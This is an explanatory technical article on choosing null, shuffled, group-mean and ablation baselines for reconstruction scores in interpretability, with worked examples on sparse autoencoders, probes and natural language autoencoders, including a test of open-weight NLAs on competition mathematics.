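# Null-input and shuffled-input baselines for reconstruction scores in interpretability

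## What reconstruction scores measure and why they need a baseline

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained neural networks. Their tools turn a network's internal numbers into something a person can inspect, such as a short list of features, a yes-or-no label or a paragraph of English. Researchers usually grade a tool by how well it rebuilds the internal numbers, a label they already know, or the network's own behaviour, and this grade is called a reconstruction score. A tool can score quite well by reproducing what all inputs have in common, so part of any score may have nothing to do with the particular input. To measure that part, researchers compute a baseline, which is the score the same procedure gives after they remove the information the tool should be using.

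In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a model's activations from a small set of learned features. On the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance. But about 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction, because a few activations are enormous. Outside this direction, the autoencoders left 33% of the variance unexplained. A reconstruction that matched the position along the dominant direction and used the average for everything else would also have scored about 99.9%. The dominant direction may also have little to do with the text. Delisle and Tan note that earlier research found the enormous values can stay mostly the same whatever the input.

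Their tools still account for 67% of what lies outside that direction, so they have some use. But this is much lower than the headline score of 99.96%, and a reader can't infer it from that score alone.

### Tokens, layers, activations and loss

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers, a few thousand in a model of Qwen's size, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list using information from the lists of earlier tokens. An activation is the list at one layer and one token position. It is a vector, a point in a space of a few thousand dimensions, so it has a length, a direction and a distance from other activations.

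After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a probability for every possible next token. The loss measures how bad these predictions are. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. For a single token, the loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5, 4.6 when p is 0.01, and 0 when p is 1. Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what each layer does, until the loss is low. Nobody assigns meanings to the individual numbers in an activation during this process, so researchers need tools to interpret them.

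### Sparse autoencoders, probes and explainer models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder gives every dictionary vector a strength, nearly always zero. Its decoder multiplies the vectors by their strengths and adds them up. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, write this as

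z = TopK(A(x − b))

r = Dz + b

where x is the activation, r the reconstruction, z the list of strengths, A the encoder's matrix, D the dictionary with one vector per column, and b a learned offset. TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero. Delisle and Tan used k = 64 and a dictionary with four times as many vectors as the activation has numbers; the largest dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained, on activations from GPT-4, had 16 million. Training brings r as close to x as it can, in the hope that each dictionary vector will correspond to a feature that means something to the model.

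Without a limit on how many vectors may be active, a perfect reconstruction score is easy to achieve. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, compares them with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that re-expresses the activation along new axes. With as many axes as the activation has numbers, this method reconstructs everything perfectly but only rotates the data. Gao and colleagues point to the opposite extreme, an infinitely large dictionary with one active vector at a time. It could hold an entry for every possible activation, so its reconstruction would also be perfect, but it would contain no structure. An SAE's score therefore means little without the number of active vectors and the size of the dictionary.

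A probe is a small classifier or regressor that reads one property from activations. Suppose the property is whether a film review is positive. The researcher runs many labelled reviews through the network, collects the activations, and fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

comes out near 1 for positive reviews and near 0 for negative ones. The network itself stays as it was. What a good probe establishes is that the property is decodable from the activation, and this is less than it may seem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a common mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim, and gives as its example decodability that researchers report as evidence that the network computes the concept.

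An explainer model is a language model that turns another model's activations into text or answers questions about them. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, for example, take activations as part of their prompt and answer free-form questions, such as what secret word the other model is hiding. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) explains activations without being asked questions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) builds one from two copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a token in its prompt and writes an explanation of under 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It receives only the explanation and converts it back into a vector. After a warm start on summaries written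 by another language model, the two copies are trained together to reconstruct the activation as accurately as possible. The score measures the accuracy of the reconstructed vector, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nothing in the training objective requires the explanation to be readable or related to what the activation contains.

### The formulas, and what 0 and 1 mean

Let x be an activation, r the tool's reconstruction of it, and m the mean of all activations in the dataset. The simplest score is the squared error,

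‖x − r‖² = (x₁ − r₁)² + (x₂ − r₂)² + …

averaged over the dataset. Zero means a perfect reconstruction. There is no upper limit, and a value of 1 has no fixed meaning, because the error grows with the size of the activations. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) notes that later layers tend to have longer activations, so that raw errors from different layers or models are not comparable.

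The fraction of variance explained (FVE) removes the scale by dividing by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖x − r‖²) / (average of ‖x − m‖²)

A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1. A tool that always outputs m has an FVE of 0, and a tool that does worse has a negative FVE. Gao and colleagues report 1 − FVE as the normalised error; Delisle and Tan call it the fraction of variance unexplained. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

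FVE's built-in baseline, the mean, can mislead when a few directions supply most of the variance. If w is the share of the variance along the dominant direction, the total unexplained fraction is w times the unexplained fraction along that direction, plus (1 − w) times the unexplained fraction everywhere else. In the Qwen case, w is about 0.9989 and there is almost no error along the dominant direction, so an error of 33% everywhere else adds only 0.0011 × 0.33, or roughly 0.04%, to the total.

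Cosine similarity compares directions only:

cos(x, r) = x·r / (‖x‖ ‖r‖)

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Slava Chalnev independently developed a round trip much like the NLA, described in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, and got a cosine similarity of about 0.8.

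Whether an average cosine of 0.8 is good depends on how well a tool could score by always giving the same answer, which the cosine doesn't take into account. Suppose that every activation has length 1 and that their mean m has length 0.7, as can happen when they all point roughly the same way. A tool that always answers m then has an average cosine of exactly 0.7 but an FVE of 0. For two vectors of length 1, the squared error equals 2 − 2cos, so a tool with unit-length reconstructions and an average cosine of 0.8 has an FVE of 1 − 0.4/0.51, or about 0.22. This conversion matters for NLAs in particular. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) points out that their training normalises both vectors before comparing them, which makes the objective a cosine even though the published score is an FVE.

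A probe that assigns labels is usually scored by accuracy, the fraction of its answers that are correct. Accuracy ranges from 0 to 1, but a probe can score well above 0 without using the activation, so 0 is the wrong baseline. Guessing at random between two equally common labels gives 0.5 on average. If 90% of the reviews in the test set are positive, a probe that always answers "positive" gets 0.9.

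Researchers can also score a tool by how its reconstructions affect the network's own predictions. Gao and colleagues replace the activation with its reconstruction, run the rest of the network, and measure how much the loss rises. Turning that rise into a number between 0 and 1 requires choosing a worst case for comparison, and this choice affects the score a good deal.

### What a score may reflect

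A reconstruction can resemble its target for several reasons, some of which reveal more about the input than others. It may reproduce structure common to all inputs, such as the mean activation, or a coarse fact that many inputs share, such as the current token, language or topic. It may also reproduce content specific to the input.

In one of Chalnev's examples, the text is a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob. At the token "She", the description of the activation has a girl called Sarah giving away marbles. The description gets the coarse facts right (a female character hands counted objects to somebody) but the specific ones wrong. It may still reconstruct the activation rather well if the activation mostly encodes the coarse facts. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) also distinguishes the gist of an input from its specific facts.

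For FVE the split has an exact form. Sort the activations into groups by one coarse fact, say the current token, and let g be the mean of the group to which x belongs. Then

average of ‖x − m‖² = average of ‖g − m‖² + average of ‖x − g‖²

The left side is the total variance. The right side is the sum of the variance between groups, which the token explains, and the variance within groups, which it does not. A predictor that uses only the token and outputs g has an FVE equal to the between-group share of the total variance. This is the group-mean baseline. Suppose it is 0.6. A tool with an FVE of 0.55 may have used only the token. A tool with an FVE of 0.75 must have used more, because no predictor can exceed 0.6 using the token alone. At least 0.15 of that tool's score comes from differences between activations that share a token.

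A tool that captures only the topic of a prompt is adequate for sorting activations by topic, but not for finding out whether a model has detected a particular trick in that prompt. Such a tool can still get a high reconstruction score, so a high score doesn't show that the tool is suitable for the second use.

### What a control can replace

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the standard analysis, which identified brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis did not correct for the number of tests it ran, but even someone unaware of this could tell the result was wrong because the salmon was dead. Controls for reconstruction scores work on the same principle. The researcher replaces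 one part of the procedure with something that cannot contain the information of interest, leaves the rest unchanged, and computes the score again.

| What the control replaces | What goes in its place | Rival explanation that it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The input to the tool | An empty text, a zero or mean vector, noise, or no activation at all | The tool does as well from averages, from the wording of the question or from general knowledge |
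| The pairing | The reconstruction, explanation or activation that belongs to a different input from the same dataset | The output fits the dataset as a whole and would suit any other input about equally well |
| The labels | Random labels, either fixed for each word type or shuffled among the examples | The tool is flexible enough to memorise whatever labels it gets |
| The tool's parameters | A random dictionary, a random encoder or another untrained part | Enough random components fit the data without having learned anything |
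| The network's weights | The same architecture with untrained or randomised weights | The result comes from the text and the architecture, and the network's training has no part in it |

If the score hardly moves, the rival explanation suffices. If it falls to the level of chance, that particular explanation is out, though the others are not. In between, one can express the score as a share of the distance between the baseline and perfection:

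adjusted score = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Dingeto rescales the cosine this way, using mismatched activations as the baseline. Denamganaï does the same for monitors that must pick the true account of a conversation from several false ones. A score of 0.8 with a baseline of 0.7 becomes 0.33.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* distinguishes two ways an explainer model may answer correctly without reading anything deep from the activation. It may use its own knowledge, since it is itself a capable language model, or it may recover the nearby text from the activation and answer from that text, which is called text inversion. Withholding the activation tests for the explainer's own knowledge but not for text inversion, because without the activation there is no text to recover. To test for text inversion, the researcher has to give the explainer the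 text instead of the activation and see whether its answers are just as good. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) raise this question in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, where privileged information means what the explainer could have learned only from the internals of the model it is explaining.

One control is therefore often too few. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) has a receiving model reproduce a set of judgements from labelled examples. It computes two baselines, one with the labels shuffled among the examples and one with only the prompt template and no examples, and reports only how far the reconstruction score exceeds the higher baseline.

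## Compare the reconstruction with a constant and with shuffled pairs

The constant and shuffled baselines need no training and only a few lines of code. The constant baseline replaces every reconstruction with one fixed vector, usually the mean activation. The shuffled baseline keeps the reconstructions but compares each one with the activation from a different input. Which scores count as good depends on the metric and on the data used to compute the mean.

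### What a constant earns

Suppose that every activation has length 1 and that their mean m has length 0.8. A tool that always outputs m has an average cosine similarity of 0.8. The average squared length of the activations (1) is the sum of the squared length of the mean (0.64) and the variance around it (0.36), so the tool's average squared error is 0.36. Dividing this error by the average squared length gives a respectable-looking score of 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. But as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out, the variance is this tool's own error, so dividing by the variance instead gives an FVE of 0.

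| Constant output | Average cosine | Squared error | Score relative to squared length | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mean m, of length 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0 |
| m stretched to length 1 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| The zero vector | undefined | 1.00 | 0 | −1.78 |

Researchers use both denominators, sometimes in the same paper. *SharedSAE* (2026), which proposes one feature dictionary for several language models, divides each squared error by that activation's squared length during training and reports a centred FVE at evaluation. On the activations above, a dictionary that had learned only m would have a training error of 0.36. A reader who mistook this error for unexplained variance would think the dictionary had explained 64% of the variance.

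The stretched mean in the second row matters for NLAs because their reconstructors output vectors of length 1. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that the smallest error such a reconstructor can achieve is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the mean of all activations compatible with the explanation. If the explanation is useless, μ equals m and the error is 2 − 2(0.8) = 0.4. An NLA that had learned only the average activation would thus have an FVE of −0.11. Some researchers use 0.4 as the denominator instead, which gives this NLA an FVE of 0. The two denominators differ by a factor of 2/(1 + ‖m‖), or 1.11 here, and the factor approaches 1 as the activations become more alike.

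### Where the shared part comes from

The average cosine between random pairs gives an estimate of the length of the mean activation, m. If x and x′ are two activations of length 1 drawn independently, their average cosine is m·m, or ‖m‖². So if random pairs have an average cosine of 0.64, a constant scores √0.64 = 0.8.

*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) uses this random-pair cosine as its measure of anisotropy, the tendency of activations to point in similar directions. To find the cause, it splits the cosine of two vectors u and v into one contribution per coordinate,

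uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

and averages each contribution over many token pairs. A few "rogue dimensions" dominate the total. The shared direction is thus mostly the work of a handful of coordinates with very large values. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) reports the same pattern in wav2vec2, a speech model, where a few coordinates have mean values far above the median.

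A large mean inflates cosines and uncentred scores, but FVE subtracts it. Coordinates that are large for some tokens and small for others do distort FVE, because they contribute to the variance. To measure how much of this effect comes from the first token of each text, Delisle and Tan recomputed the dominant direction after dropping the first position, and again after also dropping special tokens such as the marker that opens a text.

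| Model | Variance along the dominant direction, all tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

Dropping the first token is a common precaution that works for GPT-2 but has almost no effect for Qwen. For Llama, the effect depends on the set-up. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama without the usual opening marker, the dominant direction still accounted for 91% of the variance after they dropped the first token.

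How a researcher splits the text can also change the score a good deal. A released SAE for Pythia-160M has an FVE of 0.976 on pieces of 128 tokens and 0.881 on pieces of 2,049 tokens. The short pieces score higher because they contain more of the enormous activations, which are easy to reconstruct. Outside the dominant direction, the SAE does slightly better on the long pieces, leaving 17.8% of the variance unexplained, compared with 19.4% on the short ones.

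Extreme activations can also lower a score. Qwen Scope is a released set of SAEs trained without extreme activations. Delisle and Tan found that one of its dictionaries had an FVE of −0.02 on all tokens, marginally worse than a constant. After they removed the longest 0.8% of activations, it scored 0.76. A baseline is therefore comparable with a score only if both use exactly the same tokens.

### What shuffled pairs measure

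Let x be an activation, r its reconstruction, and x′ an activation from an unrelated input in the same dataset. Let m be the mean activation and q the mean reconstruction. Expanding the two squared errors gives

matched error = average of ‖x‖² + average of ‖r‖² − 2 × average of x·r

shuffled error = average of ‖x‖² + average of ‖r‖² − 2 m·q

The first two terms are identical because shuffling changes only the pairing. In the last term, x′ is independent of r, so the average of their product is the product of their averages. Subtracting leaves

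shuffled error − matched error = 2 × (average of x·r − m·q)

The expression in brackets is the total covariance between activation and reconstruction, meaning the covariance of xᵢ with rᵢ summed over all coordinates. It is zero when the reconstruction varies without any linear relation to the activation. (If the shuffle never pairs an item with itself, the difference is larger by a factor of n/(n − 1), which is under 3% even for 39 items.)

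An ideal reconstructor outputs the average of all activations compatible with the information it has. Its mean output is m, and its covariance with the activations equals its own variance, which is fV if its FVE is f and the activations have variance V. Its error on matched pairs is (1 − f)V. Shuffling adds twice this covariance to the error, which becomes (1 + f)V, so the shuffled FVE is −f. For example, an ideal tool with an FVE of 0.75 falls to −0.75 when shuffled. A tool that always outputs m scores 0 on both matched and shuffled pairs.

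A good tool scores worse than a constant when its reconstructions are shuffled, because a detailed reconstruction of the wrong activation is further off, on average, than the mean. The better the tool, the lower its shuffled score. The shuffled score can also be used to check the code. Across a whole dataset, the shuffled error equals V plus the average squared distance of the reconstructions from m, so the shuffled FVE can be above zero only through sampling error. If it is clearly positive, the pairs are probably not independent, or the mean comes from other data.

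### A fixed bias

A tool may track the differences between inputs correctly and still add the same vector b to every reconstruction. If the tool had no bias before, this raises both the matched and the shuffled error by ‖b‖². FVE falls by ‖b‖²/V, but the gap between the two errors stays the same because adding a constant to the reconstructions doesn't change their covariance with the inputs.

Suppose the tool is ideal except for the bias, with f = 0.6 and ‖b‖² = 0.7V. Its FVE is −0.1, which is worse than a constant, and its shuffled FVE is −1.3. The gap between the shuffled and unshuffled errors is 1.2V, the same as it would be without the bias, and subtracting b raises the FVE to 0.6. A researcher who compared the tool only with a constant might discard it, even though it needs only that one correction.

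Some versions of FVE make this correction silently. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines the score, summed over coordinates i, as

1 − Σ Var(xᵢ − rᵢ) / Σ Var(xᵢ)

The variance of the error ignores any constant error, so the biased tool would score 0.6 on this version and −0.1 on the usual one. The usual version is right if the reconstruction has to replace the activation, because the bias makes it a worse replacement. The variance version is more informative about whether the tool can distinguish between inputs.

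The gap also has a weakness, because it grows with the size of the reconstruction's deviations from the mean. A tool that doubled every deviation from the mean would have an FVE of 0 and a gap of 4V, twice that of a perfect tool. So the gap can't replace FVE, and it makes sense to report both.

A tie with the constant does not prove that an explanation is empty, because the baselines measure only information that changes the reconstructor's best guess. Lek and colleagues give an example with activations that point up, down, left or right equally often. The explanation "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities. But the mean of left and right is zero, which is also the mean of all four directions, so the explanation does not help a reconstructor that has to output a single vector.

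### The floor under a cosine

Dingeto's rescaled cosine,

(cos − floor) / (1 − floor)

takes its floor from mismatched pairs. The released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B scores 0.84 on ordinary web text. Dingeto then uses the score to audit single claims in the explanations.

This number is not on the same scale as FVE. For vectors of length 1, the squared error is 2 − 2cos, so the floor-normalised cosine equals one minus the matched error divided by the shuffled error. For an ideal reconstructor this is

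1 − (1 − f)/(1 + f) = 2f/(1 + f)

which is higher than f unless f is 0 or 1. An FVE of 0.75 becomes 0.86. Going the other way, 0.84 corresponds to an FVE of roughly 0.72. (The conversion is approximate, as a reconstructor restricted to length 1 can't be quite ideal.) This fits the other evidence on Qwen: *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives 0.75 for Anthropic's NLA and 0.70 for a retrained one that used a fifth of the data. A reader who compared 0.84 with 0.75 directly would see an improvement that isn't there.

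The shuffled floor can also be lower than a constant's score. On the earlier activations, whose mean has length 0.8, a nearly ideal tool with an FVE of 0.75 produces outputs with an average squared length of 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.36 = 0.91 before stretching. If the outputs all have about the same length, the tool's cosine is √0.91, or 0.95, and its shuffled floor is 0.64/0.95, or 0.67. A constant scores 0.8. The tool's normalised score is therefore 0.86 with the shuffled floor but 0.77 with the constant. The tool looks better with the shuffled floor because the penalty for wrong detail lowers that floor.

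### Predictors that know one coarse fact

A constant is easy to beat because it does not depend on the input. The group-mean baseline is harder to beat, and its FVE is the between-group share of the variance.

In GPT-2, dropping the first token of each text cuts the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 4%, so nearly all of the variance along that direction comes from one position. A predictor with one output for first tokens and another for all others could have an FVE of around 0.96 if the first-token activations resemble each other closely. Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAEs score 0.996, which is less impressive against 0.96 than against 0. The SAEs still scored 0.91 when Delisle and Tan removed the unusually long activations, so they also reconstruct ordinary activations well.

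Another baseline uses only the current token, and shows how much of an SAE's score could come from a lookup table with one entry per token. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) compares the final activations of 38,000 prompts with the activations that single tokens produce alone. The cosines were very high in every model and layer, and the prompt's own last token was often close to the best match among all tokens. Part of any raw cosine comes from the shared direction, so the comparison includes the prompt's first token as a control. The same paper finds that SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately after common short sequences of tokens than after rare ones, and argues that SAEs partly memorise such sequences.

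Such a table can overfit. If a token occurs only once in the data, its activation is its own group mean, so the baseline reconstructs it perfectly. In a group of five, the error around the group's own mean is on average 0.8 times the true within-group variance, while the error around a mean computed from five other examples is 1.2 times that variance. Researchers should therefore leave out the activation being scored when they compute its group mean, and put rare tokens in broader groups.

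A dataset is a group too, and this is why the mean in FVE has to come from the data under evaluation. If m₀ is the mean of some other corpus, then

average of ‖x − m₀‖² = average of ‖x − m‖² + ‖m − m₀‖²

and the second term inflates the denominator. Suppose a set of mathematics prompts has a variance of 0.10, a tool has an error of 0.12 on them, and the mean of general web text lies at a squared distance of 0.30 from their own mean. With their own mean, the FVE is 1 − 0.12/0.10 = −0.2. With the web-text mean it is 1 − 0.12/0.40 = 0.7. The tool gets all of this credit for recognising that the prompts are mathematics. That is a real ability, but it's no help to someone who wants to know what the model did with a particular problem.

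### Stricter ways to shuffle

Shuffling across a whole corpus has the same weakness as the constant. The new partner usually differs in topic, language and current token, so a tool that conveys only the topic will show a clear gap. If we shuffle within each topic instead, the gap equals twice the average covariance within topics, which is zero for a tool that conveys only the topic.

The difference can be large. Suppose the topic explains 60% of the variance. The table shows the FVE of two ideal tools that both identify the topic correctly.

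| Tool | Correct pairs | Shuffled across the corpus | Shuffled within the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conveys only the topic | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.60 |
| Conveys the topic and some detail | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.45 |

Both tools appear to depend heavily on the right input when pairs are shuffled across the corpus, but the first tool's score doesn't change when they are shuffled within a topic. In general, if an ideal tool has an FVE of f and captures a group-mean baseline of b, it will score 2b − f when pairs are shuffled within groups.

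Activations tend to be more similar when they are closer together in a text. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, subtracted the mean activation and measured the average product of activations at two positions in the same text. In Gemma 2 9B, this similarity fell more slowly with distance in deeper layers. Removing the SAE features that stayed active over long stretches reduced it, but removing a short-lived feature did not. Shuffling pairs within the same text is therefore a more demanding baseline than shuffling across texts, particularly in deep layers. The wav2vec2 researchers plotted random pairs from the same recording separately from pairs from different recordings.

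The strictest version pairs each input with a very similar one. Lek and colleagues built 658 pairs of closely related texts that give opposite answers to a question. For example, Alice lends Bob a book in one text and Bob lends Alice a book in the other, and the question is who lent it. A judge model receives only an NLA's explanation and assigns a probability to the correct answer, once with the explanation of the right text and once with the explanation of the other. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. An explanation that mentions only that a book was lent scores zero.

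On three open models, the score started at roughly 0.6 to 1.1 after the NLAs' supervised warm start. It reached 1.2 to 2.4 within the first few hundred updates of reconstruction training, which means the right explanation made the correct answer about 3 to 11 times as probable as the twin's explanation did. This is good evidence that NLA explanations contain more than the topic. Some of the gap comes from the twin's explanation misleading the judge, so Lek and colleagues also measure the judge's answers with no explanation and report the gain from the right explanation and the loss from the wrong one separately. The squared-error gap also has these two parts. For an ideal tool, half of it is improvement on the constant and half is the penalty for wrong detail.

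### Open-weight NLAs on competition mathematics

A 2026 test applied these baselines to a task very different from ordinary web text. The testers used the released NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B to check whether their explanations reveal how a model solves a problem without writing out any steps. The roughly 900 problems came from American middle-school and Hungarian high-school competitions. Each prompt contained ten worked examples and stated the problem five times, and the model had to answer immediately. The testers ran the NLA on the activation at the last position before the answer.

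The testers used the mean of the activations on these problems, scaled to length 1, as the constant. Qwen's NLA did worse than this constant overall. The problems may have been too hard for Qwen, leaving no reasoning in the activation for the NLA to describe, but this can't be the main explanation. Qwen solved 39 of the 123 easiest problems, those that Claude Opus 4.5 estimated a typical entrant in a selective American contest could solve within a minute, and the NLA's reconstruction beat the constant on only 10 of those 39.

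Comparing the reconstructions with the wrong problems told a different story. The errors were higher than with the right problems, so the NLA was registering some differences between them. This is the pattern that a fixed bias produces, and the testers corrected for one by shifting the reconstructions to the right mean:

corrected r = r − (mean of the reconstructions) + (mean of the activations)

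with each vector rescaled to length 1 before and after. More than three quarters of the 123 reconstructions then beat the constant. A large part of the poor score was thus a single wrong direction common to all the problems.

The correction could have improved the score unfairly, since it uses the activations the NLA is supposed to reconstruct. The testers therefore computed the two means with one problem left out, and then with half of the problems left out, and the result hardly changed. They also tried searching for the single best vector to add to the reconstructions of 122 problems and applying it to the one left out. This did badly, with an average error 2.05 times that of the constant, far worse than with no correction. An activation in this model has 3,584 coordinates, so a vector fitted to only 122 examples can easily overfit.

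The same NLA has an FVE of about 0.75 on ordinary text. This is consistent with the mathematics result, because all the mathematics activations come from the same position in prompts with the same layout and the same ten examples. They presumably resemble each other much more than activations from random web pages do. That makes the constant harder to beat, and the score depends on the small differences between the activations.

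In a further comparison, the testers kept a problem's wording and changed only its key number. This time, the errors with the right and wrong versions were about equal. Qwen's NLA distinguished between different problems but was largely insensitive to their numbers, and an account of a calculation is of little use without them.

Some of the missing information may not have been in the activations. The testers trained probes to predict the first token of Gemma's answer. At the last layer, the probes were right about 80% of the time. At the layer the NLA reads, about two thirds of the way through the network, they did no better than always guessing "1", which was right 35% of the time. The probes had little training data, so this result is tentative. But if Gemma hadn't yet computed the answer at that layer, leaving it out shouldn't count against the NLA.

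The explanations seldom accounted for Gemma's errors. Gemma got 763 problems wrong, and the graders, all instances of Claude Opus 4.7, found even an ambiguous hint of the cause in only about 3% of the explanations. They found a reasonably clear hint in only two explanations. The testers also checked the graders with a mismatched pairing, resubmitting explanations from wrong answers but telling the graders that Gemma had answered correctly. Most scores changed as they should, but the graders became more willing to say that an explanation pointed to the correct answer, although neither had changed. A few of the grades therefore depended on what the graders believed about Gemma's output.

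### Steering vectors from the wrong problem

If an explanation identifies a mistake, editing the explanation might correct it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had introduced a way to do this. The researcher changes some words in the explanation, runs both versions through the reconstructor, and subtracts one reconstructed vector from the other. The difference, d, is a steering vector. Adding it to the original activation x gives

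x + α‖x‖ d/‖d‖

where α sets the strength, and the model then continues from the altered activation. Because d is a difference between two reconstructions, any fixed bias cancels out. An NLA with a poor FVE could still produce useful steering vectors.

In one striking success from the mathematics test, the task was to find the smallest positive n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. According to the explanation, Gemma was looking for a pseudoprime or Carmichael number, a composite number that passes a standard test for primes, and 561 is the smallest Carmichael number. The testers edited the explanation to refer to powers of two with composite neighbours, and Gemma answered 6 when steered with the resulting vector.

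They tried the same on 65 problems whose explanations mentioned something wrong or irrelevant that they could edit out. The steering vectors corrected 11 of the 65 answers, and giving each problem the vector from another problem chosen at random corrected 10.

The vectors mostly pointed in different directions, so the method can't easily be defended by supposing that they all share a "fix the mistake" direction. Gemma seems to have often been so close to the right answer that almost any push of this kind would correct it. Pushes could also change Llama's answer, but never to the right one in these tests. With only 65 problems, the test could have missed a true advantage of ten percentage points for the matching vectors. Still, the 11 corrections alone are not evidence that the explanations had identified the mistakes.

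Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a weaker control in a similar experiment. They edited explanations so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward, and the resulting vector made Claude Opus 4.6 choose odd numbers more often than a random vector did. A vector from another edited explanation would be a better control than a random vector, because it controls for everything that reconstructed edits have in common as well as the size of the push. Their experiment with rhymes needs this control less. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation, and the model ended its line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. An edit taken from an unrelated text would be unlikely to produce those particular words.

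## Choose the ablation baseline when the score is the model's own loss

A reconstruction can be close to the original activation and still lack the part the network needs, so researchers also measure how much the loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the activation. They convert this rise to a percentage by comparing it with a worst case, usually an ablation, which replaces the activation with a value chosen without regard to the input. A harsher ablation raises the loss more, which gives the same reconstruction a better score.

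*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical procedure, using 1,000 texts of 128 tokens that played no part in training the SAE:

1. Run the network as usual and record its average loss, the clean loss.
2. Run it again on the same texts, but swap each activation at the SAE's layer for its reconstruction. The later layers work from the reconstruction, and the loss usually rises.
3. Run it a third time with a vector of zeros in place of each activation.

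The score is the share of the ablation's damage that the reconstruction avoids:

loss recovered = (ablated loss − loss with the reconstruction) / (ablated loss − clean loss)

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%. If the baseline is zero ablation, an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) note in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.

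In this invented example, an SAE reconstructs the output of one MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token position separately. The clean loss is 3.0, and the loss with the reconstruction is 3.5. The table shows the SAE's score against three ablations, and how a tool that always outputs the mean would score.

| Ablation | Ablated loss | Loss recovered by the SAE | Loss recovered by the mean |
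|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.0 | 94% | 50% |
| Mean | 7.0 | 88% | 0% |
| Best constant | 5.0 | 75% | −100% |

The SAE adds 0.5 to the loss in every row. Its score falls from 94% to 75% only because the ablations raise the loss by different amounts. With zero ablation as the baseline, the mean scores 50% and the best constant scores 75%, although neither uses the input.

A model that gave each of 50,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of 10.8. The zero-ablated network in this example does slightly worse, with a loss of 11.0, so it isn't hard for an SAE to improve on it.

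### What each ablation removes

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing an activation can harm the predictions. In deletion, the network loses the information that the activation carried about the input. In spoofing, the replacement carries false information, so later layers may process the text as if it were a different text, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

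Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete everything specific to the input, but they replace it with different values and so cause different amounts of spoofing.

| Ablation | Replacement | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | The reconstruction supplies much of what the network needs here, which may include the average |
| Mean | The average activation over a dataset | The reconstruction works better than the average |
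| Resample | The activation from another input | The reconstruction works better than a real activation from the wrong input |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | The reconstruction supplies information about the particular input |

Zero ablation also removes a part's average output, which later layers received on every training text. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains why this can do so much harm. All parts of a language model read from and write to one running total, the residual stream. Setting even an irrelevant part's output to zero changes this total and can push relevant parts in later layers outside their normal range.

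Mean ablation replaces each activation with the average, so it usually disturbs the later layers less than zero ablation does. But the mean may not resemble any real activation. For instance, in models with very large activations at the first token, a separate mean for that position would be more realistic.

Resample ablation uses only real activations, taken from a different input. On average, they are further from the original activations than the mean is, for the same reason that shuffled reconstructions do worse than a constant. When all the activations at a layer come from another text, the later layers in effect continue that text. Their predictions may be confident but wrong for the original text, which can increase the loss more than vague predictions would.

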